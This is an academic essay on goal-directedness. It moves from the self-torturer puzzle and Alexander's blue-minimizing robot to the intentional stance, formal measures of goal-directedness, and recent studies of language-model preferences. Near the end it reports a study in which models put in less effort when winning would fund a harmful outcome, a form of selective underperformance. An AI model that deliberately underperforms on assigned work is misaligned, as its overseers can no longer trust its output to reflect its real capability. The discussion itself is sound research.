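In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum develops this into a general theory of rationality, about how people pursue long-term aims whose content is partly open. Decision theory, he writes in *Rational Powers in Action II*, replaces the pursuit of an end with preference, a comparison at a particular moment. In his theory, the pursuit of ends comes first. The self-torturer's preferences between neighbouring settings need not form a consistent ranking, because they are not the basic standard for judging whether he is rational. Thoma, whose thesis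 Tenenbaum supervised, also treats preferences between outcomes as less basic, but she puts desires first.

Tenenbaum and Raffman defend giving the self-torturer an aim that was not in the original puzzle, though this may seem like cheating. They argue that his preferences seem reasonable only because we assume he has an aim like this. Most of us would not give up a life relatively free of pain for any amount of money, which is why we understand his wish to return to 0.

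White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's permissions are too generous. Suppose you are writing an article in your office while a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation. Staying will probably shorten your life considerably, and you could finish the article just as well at home. Typing in the office is the sort of thing you have to do to write an article, but it would be absurd to stay. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the permissions have limits, and give the example of someone who must save a loved one from a burning building. White objects that they don't explain where those limits are. An obvious rule would be never to give up a substantial benefit for something that makes no appreciable difference to your aims, but a self-torturer who followed it would go all the way to 1,000.

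This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell the man when to stop, and White's imaginary plans offer him more guidance. But the problem is no reason to doubt that he has the aim, since he needs advice only because he wants to avoid a life of pain.

Richard Yetter Chappell objects in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that such aims are graded rather than vague. We want less pain rather than more, and it would be strange to write a book aiming for some vague level of sufficiency. Elson draws a similar distinction between desires that are either satisfied or not, such as wanting to see polar bears in Manitoba, and desires for more or less of something. If the self-torturer's aims are graded, he could weigh each small increase in pain against the money, as in Elson's model, and still have both aims.

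### The pedestrian who always crosses

Suppose the pedestrian also wants to be a generous person, and giving to this beggar is his main chance to be one. On our earlier scale, crossing the street is a burden of 1 and giving is a burden of 2, so each morning he would rather cross. One more crossing won't make him ungenerous, and this seems as true on the two-hundredth morning as on the first. But if he crosses on all 250 working days, he will have given nothing all year, and he would rather have given every day.

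The original pedestrian's preferences are coherent, but this man's form a cycle. He prefers a year with one crossing to a year with none, two crossings to one, and so on up to 250, but he prefers none to 250.

On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, the pedestrian has to give often enough, but not on any particular morning. If he gives about one morning in three, he may well succeed, and nobody could say which further crossing would have made him fail. White would ask whether each crossing could be part of a reasonable plan for the year. If such a plan allows about 150 crossings, he can use them whenever he likes, but he may run out by November.

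If generosity is graded, we can measure it on the same scale as his other losses. Suppose a year of giving every day is 300 units better in generosity than a year of always crossing. The average crossing then loses him 1.2 units of generosity and spares him only 1 unit of other losses. At least some of his crossings must be mistakes, even if each of them seems harmless.

Unlike the self-torturer, who can never turn the dial down, the pedestrian can make up for earlier choices. If he notices in March that he hasn't given anything since Christmas, he can stay on the near pavement for the next two weeks. Over the year, his behaviour tends towards an outcome and adjusts when he falls behind, so it meets our definition of goal-directed behaviour, even though an observer who looks only at single mornings may think he has no settled preference.

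Another man might say he wants to be generous, yet cross the street every morning for years and not mind when a friend points this out. Unless he is generous in other ways, we would begin to doubt that he has this aim, because he does nothing to pursue it. His circular preferences would not be the reason for our doubt, since the man who catches up in March has them too.

If the circles are real, both the self-torturer and the generous pedestrian are counterexamples to the no-goals step. Their aims help explain why their preferences don't form a ranking, since each man compares single steps differently from long series of steps. If the circles are only apparent, as Elson argues, the cases neither refute nor support the no-goals step.

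Duncan MacIntosh argues that if the self-torturer's preferences really are circular, he should go all the way to 1,000, because each move takes him to a setting he prefers. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he also has attitudes towards the series as a whole, and would never choose the last setting if he could choose once from all of them. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, also rejects MacIntosh's reasoning, but notes that we can't say 1,000 is far down the man's ranking, because circular preferences don't give him one. He can still judge a setting terrible without comparing it with its neighbours.

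That is a problem for the no-goals step on the mental reading, where a goal is something a person wants. Davidson's comparison of preference with length gave us a reason to doubt that someone with circular comparisons has preferences at all. But the self-torturer can want to avoid a life of agony even if his comparisons aren't preferences.

Aims also have to fit together, though less tightly than preferences in a ranking. In *Rational Powers in Action IV*, Tenenbaum describes a singer who takes up marathon running and finds that she can't sing as much as possible and also run as well as possible. On his theory, it is incoherent to pursue both aims without limits. A pedestrian who wanted never to part with a coin and also to give generously to beggars would have the same problem. To be coherent, he would have to give up one aim or settle for less of it.

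## The blue-minimizing robot: behaviour that only looks like a goal

The self-torturer has a clear aim but no consistent ranking of his options. In 2011 Alexander described the opposite case, a robot that behaves with perfect consistency but, he argued, has no aim.

The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program only makes it roll forward a short way, sweep the camera around and measure the amount of blue in each part of the picture, then fire the laser wherever that amount passes a threshold. It stops to fire and then rolls on. Someone who watched it for an afternoon would probably conclude that it exists to rid the world of blue things. Surgeons might use it to burn away cancer cells they have dyed blue, or a government might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

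Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object. A robot trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. This one rolls past the projector and fires at the hologram, and the laser goes through it. The robot does the same every time it enters the room.

Next he covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that blue things look yellow and vice versa. The lens would ruin any plan to get rid of blue, but nothing in the program makes the robot resist it. With the lens on, the robot leaves blue things alone and fires at yellow ones.

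We could still find something that the robot minimizes, such as "whatever registers as blue in the present camera, except in the case of holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to existing data that it is useless for predicting the next point. We rejected the list of dates on which the pedestrian crosses for the same reason. In Alexander's view, the robot just runs its program. If a government wanted to stop terrorists, the code did not give the robot that goal. The name "blue-minimizing" is also inaccurate because, as one commenter noticed, white things have a high blue value too, so the robot would also fire at them.

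If the pedestrian learned that the figure down the street was only a hologram, he would no longer cross the street to avoid it. Teaching the robot about holograms would not change its behaviour. Alexander imagines giving it a separate module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but can't read or change its program. The laser keeps firing at holograms even though the module understands perfectly what they are. If the module had decided that its goal was to get rid of blue, it might be ashamed to find itself shooting at yellow things and wonder why it lacked the willpower to stop.

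A commenter objected that the module is the real agent, and that someone whose limbs came under the control of such a program would conclude that she had lost control of her body, not that she cared about blue. Alexander doubted that she would notice. He replied that when a surgeon stimulates the part of a patient's brain that moves the arm, the patient often explains the movement by saying he had an itch. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained just as readily why they had picked the stockings on the right.

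### Consistent behaviour without a goal

The robot's choices are perfectly consistent. It fires at something that registers as blue whenever it can, so it never violates the weak axiom, and Shah's recipe gives a utility function that it maximises. If the robot has no goal, its behaviour supports Shah's conclusion that consistency is not enough for having a goal.

One of Alexander's commenters came close to using the no-goals step, arguing that the robot has no goal because it doesn't rank all the possible states of the world. The same commenter did not know whether people have goals. But the missing ranking seems to be the wrong reason to deny that the robot has a goal. If we stored a complete ranking in its memory, from the least blue world to the bluest, the robot would still fire at the hologram unless the ranking affected where the laser pointed. The robot lacks any way for the likely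 results of firing to affect whether it fires.

Another commenter thought that the robot does have a goal, in the same sense that a thermostat does. It acts to reduce the number of blue objects to zero, just as a thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees. A thermostat is easy to fool too. If we hold a candle next to it, the rest of the room goes cold, but we don't conclude that it never regulated the temperature.

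This commenter has a point by our definition of goal-directed behaviour, because if somebody moves a blue vase, the robot fires at the vase's new position. But it fails to adjust when the change involves a projector or a lens. Alexander conceded that the robot has goals in the sense that a thermostat does, and restated his claim to say that these goals depend on the context. So the disagreement is about how wide a range of circumstances something has to cope with before we say it has a goal. The pedestrian copes with a far wider range than the robot does.

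### Two buttons and a missed chance

Alexander later proposed tests for telling a goal from an urge. He imagines being on a diet and tempted by a cookie in front of him. If there were no cookie, but he could press a red button to teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. If a green button would remove his urge to eat cookies, he would press it without hesitation. And if somebody took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset when he remembered it later.

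Unlike the dieter, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, avoid a button that made him stop wanting to be one, and be angry if a distraction made him miss the deadline for astronaut school. Alexander concludes that the boy has a genuine preference, while the dieter has only an urge that lasts as long as the cookie is there.

We can try the same tests on the pedestrian. To test how he reacts to a missed chance to cross, suppose a phone call distracts him at the corner, so he walks up to the beggar and gives as usual. At lunch we ask whether he minds. The results depend on why he crosses.

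| Why he crosses | Would he press a button that brings about the outcome? | Would he refuse a button that removes the desire? | Does he mind having missed his chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep his money | Yes | Yes, or he would end up poorer | Yes |
| To save for better causes | Yes | Yes, or the charity would lose money | Yes |
| To be safe | Yes | Yes, if he thinks the danger is real | Yes, because he ran a risk |
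| To avoid guilt at refusing | Yes | Probably not | No, because he gave and so has no guilt |
| Out of habit | No | No | No |

A pedestrian who crosses out of habit resembles the robot, because he has no interest in reaching the other side of the street any other way. A pedestrian who wants to keep his money, help a charity or stay safe has a goal by all three tests.

The pedestrian's wish to avoid guilt is harder to classify. He would probably press a button that made him unable to feel guilty about refusing, because he could then walk past the beggar and keep his coin. By Alexander's test, that would make avoiding guilt an urge. But someone with a headache would also press a button that ended the headache, and with it her wish for relief, and that doesn't mean she never wanted relief. When a goal concerns a person's own feelings, removing the feeling can achieve the goal. A better test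 is a button that removes only the pedestrian's wish to avoid guilt and leaves him able to feel guilty. He should refuse to press that one, since he might then turn the beggar down and feel bad all day.

His answer at lunch isn't evidence against the goal either, because giving protected him from guilt just as well as crossing the street would have. He would have minded if he had left his money at home and had to refuse.

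Alexander's commenters found other weak points. One has an urge to browse an entertaining website, which is a nuisance the evening before a job interview but welcome afterwards. A person might therefore press the green button only because another goal matters more that day. Another doubted that being upset is evidence of a goal, because a machine that wanted only paper clips would have no reason to be angry if an exploding star destroyed some of its factories. A safer test would be whether someone who has missed a chance tries to make up for it. The pedestrian who crosses for the sake of a charity could cut back on something else and send the money anyway.

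With these corrections, the tests are useful, and none of them requires a ranking. The man who wants to be generous, but each time would rather cross the street than give, has circular preferences and still passes. He would welcome a button that made him generous, he doesn't want to stop caring about generosity, and he starts to catch up if he has given nothing by March. The robot is consistent but fails every test. It shoots blue things, but it would not press a button that turned everything blue to grey.

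### A definition that people fail

Alexander suspects that people are more like the robot than they think. We say that rivers want to reach the sea and that the heart speeds up because it wants to supply more blood, although neither wants anything. He thinks we make a similar mistake about ourselves. The conscious mind at least understands what a preference is, but its preferences often have little influence on daily life. For example, many people believe that helping others is the most important thing, but give far less than half of their income to charity.

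One commenter replied that if humans don't meet some definition of having goals, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, we can easily discard the definition. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a strict definition that nobody has goals. We learn the word "goal" from people who are saving for a house or training for a race, so a definition that excludes them probably defines something else.

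The reply has limits, because people can be wrong even about their clearest examples. Villagers once identified women as witches, and the right response was to conclude that there were no witches, rather than to find a definition that fit the accused. Being a witch required magical powers, which none of them had. But saying that a woman is training for a race doesn't imply that she can rank every pair of options, so the statement can still be true if she can't. Another commenter compared goals with rainbows, which we can explain without denying that they exist.

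### Dennett and useful predictions

Alexander says we attribute goals because doing so helps us predict behaviour. He could not work out the next move of a computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV* from its code, but he can predict that it will attack an undefended city on its border by assuming that it wants to win.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We treat something as having beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given those, and predict that it will do it. Rajcic and Søgaard explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that Dennett regards this as one level of explanation among others, and that we use it when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or its design. Xu and Rivera's summary in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) is roughly that, for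 Dennett, no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, and we can only ask how well that description works.

On this view, it was reasonable to call the robot a blue-minimizer until somebody brought in the hologram projector. Anyone who knows the robot's program doesn't need that description, which gives a wrong prediction once the hologram is there. We have no such program for the pedestrian, but if we assume that he wants to avoid being asked for money, we can predict that he will cross again if the beggar does. No explanation in terms of nerve cells is nearly as useful.

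One commenter worried that if goals are only a convenient way of talking, beliefs must be too, and then nobody can really be seeking the truth about the robot. Dennett held that the patterns we pick out in behaviour are real, even though we see them only by adopting the intentional stance, so he did not accept that attitudes are fictions. On his view, preferences need only be coherent enough for us to predict behaviour. We can predict that the fruit trader will take a quince for his apple, but not a stone, without finding a ranking of all three fruits.

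### How much coherence Davidson needs

Davidson sets a stricter condition in *Mental Events*. He argues that we can't attribute beliefs and desires one at a time, because each has its content only through its place among the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with someone who flips a light switch. We explain her action by her desire to turn on the light and her belief that the switch will do it, and so understand it as part of a wider system of attitudes.

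We explain the pedestrian's crossing by his wish not to be asked for money and his belief that the beggar is ahead. That explanation would fail if none of his other beliefs or actions fitted it, for instance if he thought the beggar was a lamp post, expected lamp posts to ask for money and crossed towards them. At some point we could no longer tell what he believed or wanted. Davidson thought we would then have to stop treating him as a person with attitudes at all.

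Davidson set no exact threshold, however, and he allowed for a good deal of irrationality. In an essay in *Problems of Rationality*, he discusses an example from Freud that resembles the pedestrian's case. A man in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the way home he starts to worry that it is sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and puts the branch where he found it.

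His two actions cancel each other out, but he had a reason for each. Davidson thinks he is irrational only if he went back against his own better judgement, for example if he thought the danger was too small to be worth the trip. Even then, we can describe what went wrong only because the rest of the story makes sense. He knows what a branch is, he cares about other walkers and he believes that the tram has taken him away from the park. Davidson argues that we can recognise a failure of reason only in someone who is otherwise largely rational.

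Davidson was less tolerant of circular preferences. In *Psychology as Philosophy*, he doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that a man preferred A to B, B to C and C to A all at one time. We could always suppose that he had changed his mind between the choices. Suppes recalls in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that he and Davidson ran several experiments on decision making when they were younger.

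We could say this about the fruit trader, but it would protect his coherence in the same way as adding new features to the outcomes. If he confirms all three preferences at the same time, and correctly predicts that he will pay for each swap, it is hard to believe that he keeps changing his mind. Even if Davidson is right that the trader has no definite preferences among the three fruits, almost everything else about him fits together. He wants fruit, believes that the dealer will hand it over, and knows what ten cents is worth. Davidson's argument therefore supports a much weaker claim than the no-goals step, namely that an agent would have no goals if its attitudes and actions formed no intelligible pattern, and the pedestrian is nowhere near being such an agent.

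### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They start with a possible goal, expressed as a utility function, and ask how well we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues that goal. Since it may pursue the goal badly, they consider every level of competence. For each level, they model an agent that does exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, the model takes an action with a probability proportional to

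exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where a β of zero means choosing at random and a larger β means choosing the best action more reliably. They pick the β that predicts the system best, and compare the result with a random guess. With n options, the score is

average of log p − log(1/n),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the system took.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also does so 80 per cent of the time, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Having a goal is thus a matter of degree. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

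We can score the pedestrian in the same way. Suppose the beggar is equally likely to be on either pavement, and the pedestrian takes the other one nine mornings out of ten. The pedestrian scores 0.37 for avoiding the beggar. If we consider only goals about which pavement he walks on, he scores zero, because he is on each of them half the time. The observer who recorded the crossings but not the beggar's position made this mistake.

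The fruit trader also scores zero for any goal about which fruit he holds, if the dealer offers him the three swaps equally often and charges nothing. Any utility function that predicts one of his choices better than chance predicts another worse than chance, so the best prediction comes from treating him as indifferent. He therefore scores the same as a man who tosses a coin, although his choices are completely regular. This does not establish the no-goals step, because, as MacDermott and colleagues warn, a low score means only that the outcomes we measured provide little evidence of a goal. The trader would score well on a choice between having a fruit and having none.

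The robot exposes two weaknesses of the measure. One follows from Shah's recipe, because if we let the robot's own actions be its "goal", it gets the highest possible score for firing at whatever registers as blue. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend defining goals in terms of effects on the world, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as a further option.

The other weakness is that the score depends on which situations we observe. If the robot faces a blue vase and a grey one and can shoot only one of them, it always shoots the blue vase, and scores 0.69 for reducing blue. If it has to choose between the projector and the hologram, it always shoots the hologram, which is the worst choice for reducing blue. It scores 0.69 again, because the formula counts perfect avoidance of an outcome as highly as perfect pursuit. If we observe both situations equally often, and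 the amount of blue at stake is the same in each, the robot's score falls to zero, whereas a real blue-minimizer would score 0.69 in every case. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances, as Alexander did with the projector, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse can, so we can't tell it from one looking for cheese. The same is true if both directions lead into a black hole. These examples do little to weaken the measure, because the formula gives a score of zero, and we should expect no evidence when the mouse's choices make no difference.

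Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. We could add such distinctions forever, and each would give a slightly different goal that fits the same run. The pedestrian raises the same problem, because several possible aims would lead him to cross the street on the same mornings.

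Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MacDermott and colleagues assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. If two mice race for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable. A beggar who learned where the pedestrian crosses and waited there would create the same difficulty.

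One could look inside the system instead. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models to distinguish those that had received feedback on very few words from those that had received it on every word. They use this difference as a stand-in for how goal-directed a model is. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal can take many forms inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's stored numbers which task it had learned. This doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera's result, because their classifier used the models' activity, not their stored numbers.

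Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself, though they accept that such scores can be useful. Their conclusion leaves more room for objectivity than their title suggests. An observer chooses whether to test the robot for reducing blue or for firing at blue, but she doesn't decide whether the robot shoots the projector.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both approaches. They had a language model navigate small mazes, some of which had a locked door and a key. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The key had some of the hologram's effect, but the model reached its destination in nearly 99 per cent of those runs. The researchers could also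 decode a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the destination, whereas the robot has no such map.

### Rankings in language models

Experiments on the preferences of language models also bear on whether a ranking amounts to a goal. Some of their choices are very consistent, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. Their moral choices are less consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), 36 of 60 sets of answers fitted a model of transitive preferences, and changing only the order of presentation changed whether the answers fitted in 8 of 30 comparisons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that random noise around a single ranking can't explain. One model would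 sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better than a single ranking, much as voters who are each consistent can produce a circular majority.

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models were then given writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promise preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time,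 which is no better than chance, so the rankings did not help predict how well a model would work for an outcome. The models could do better, since entries written after an instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not simply disregard the prize. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they allow that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings.
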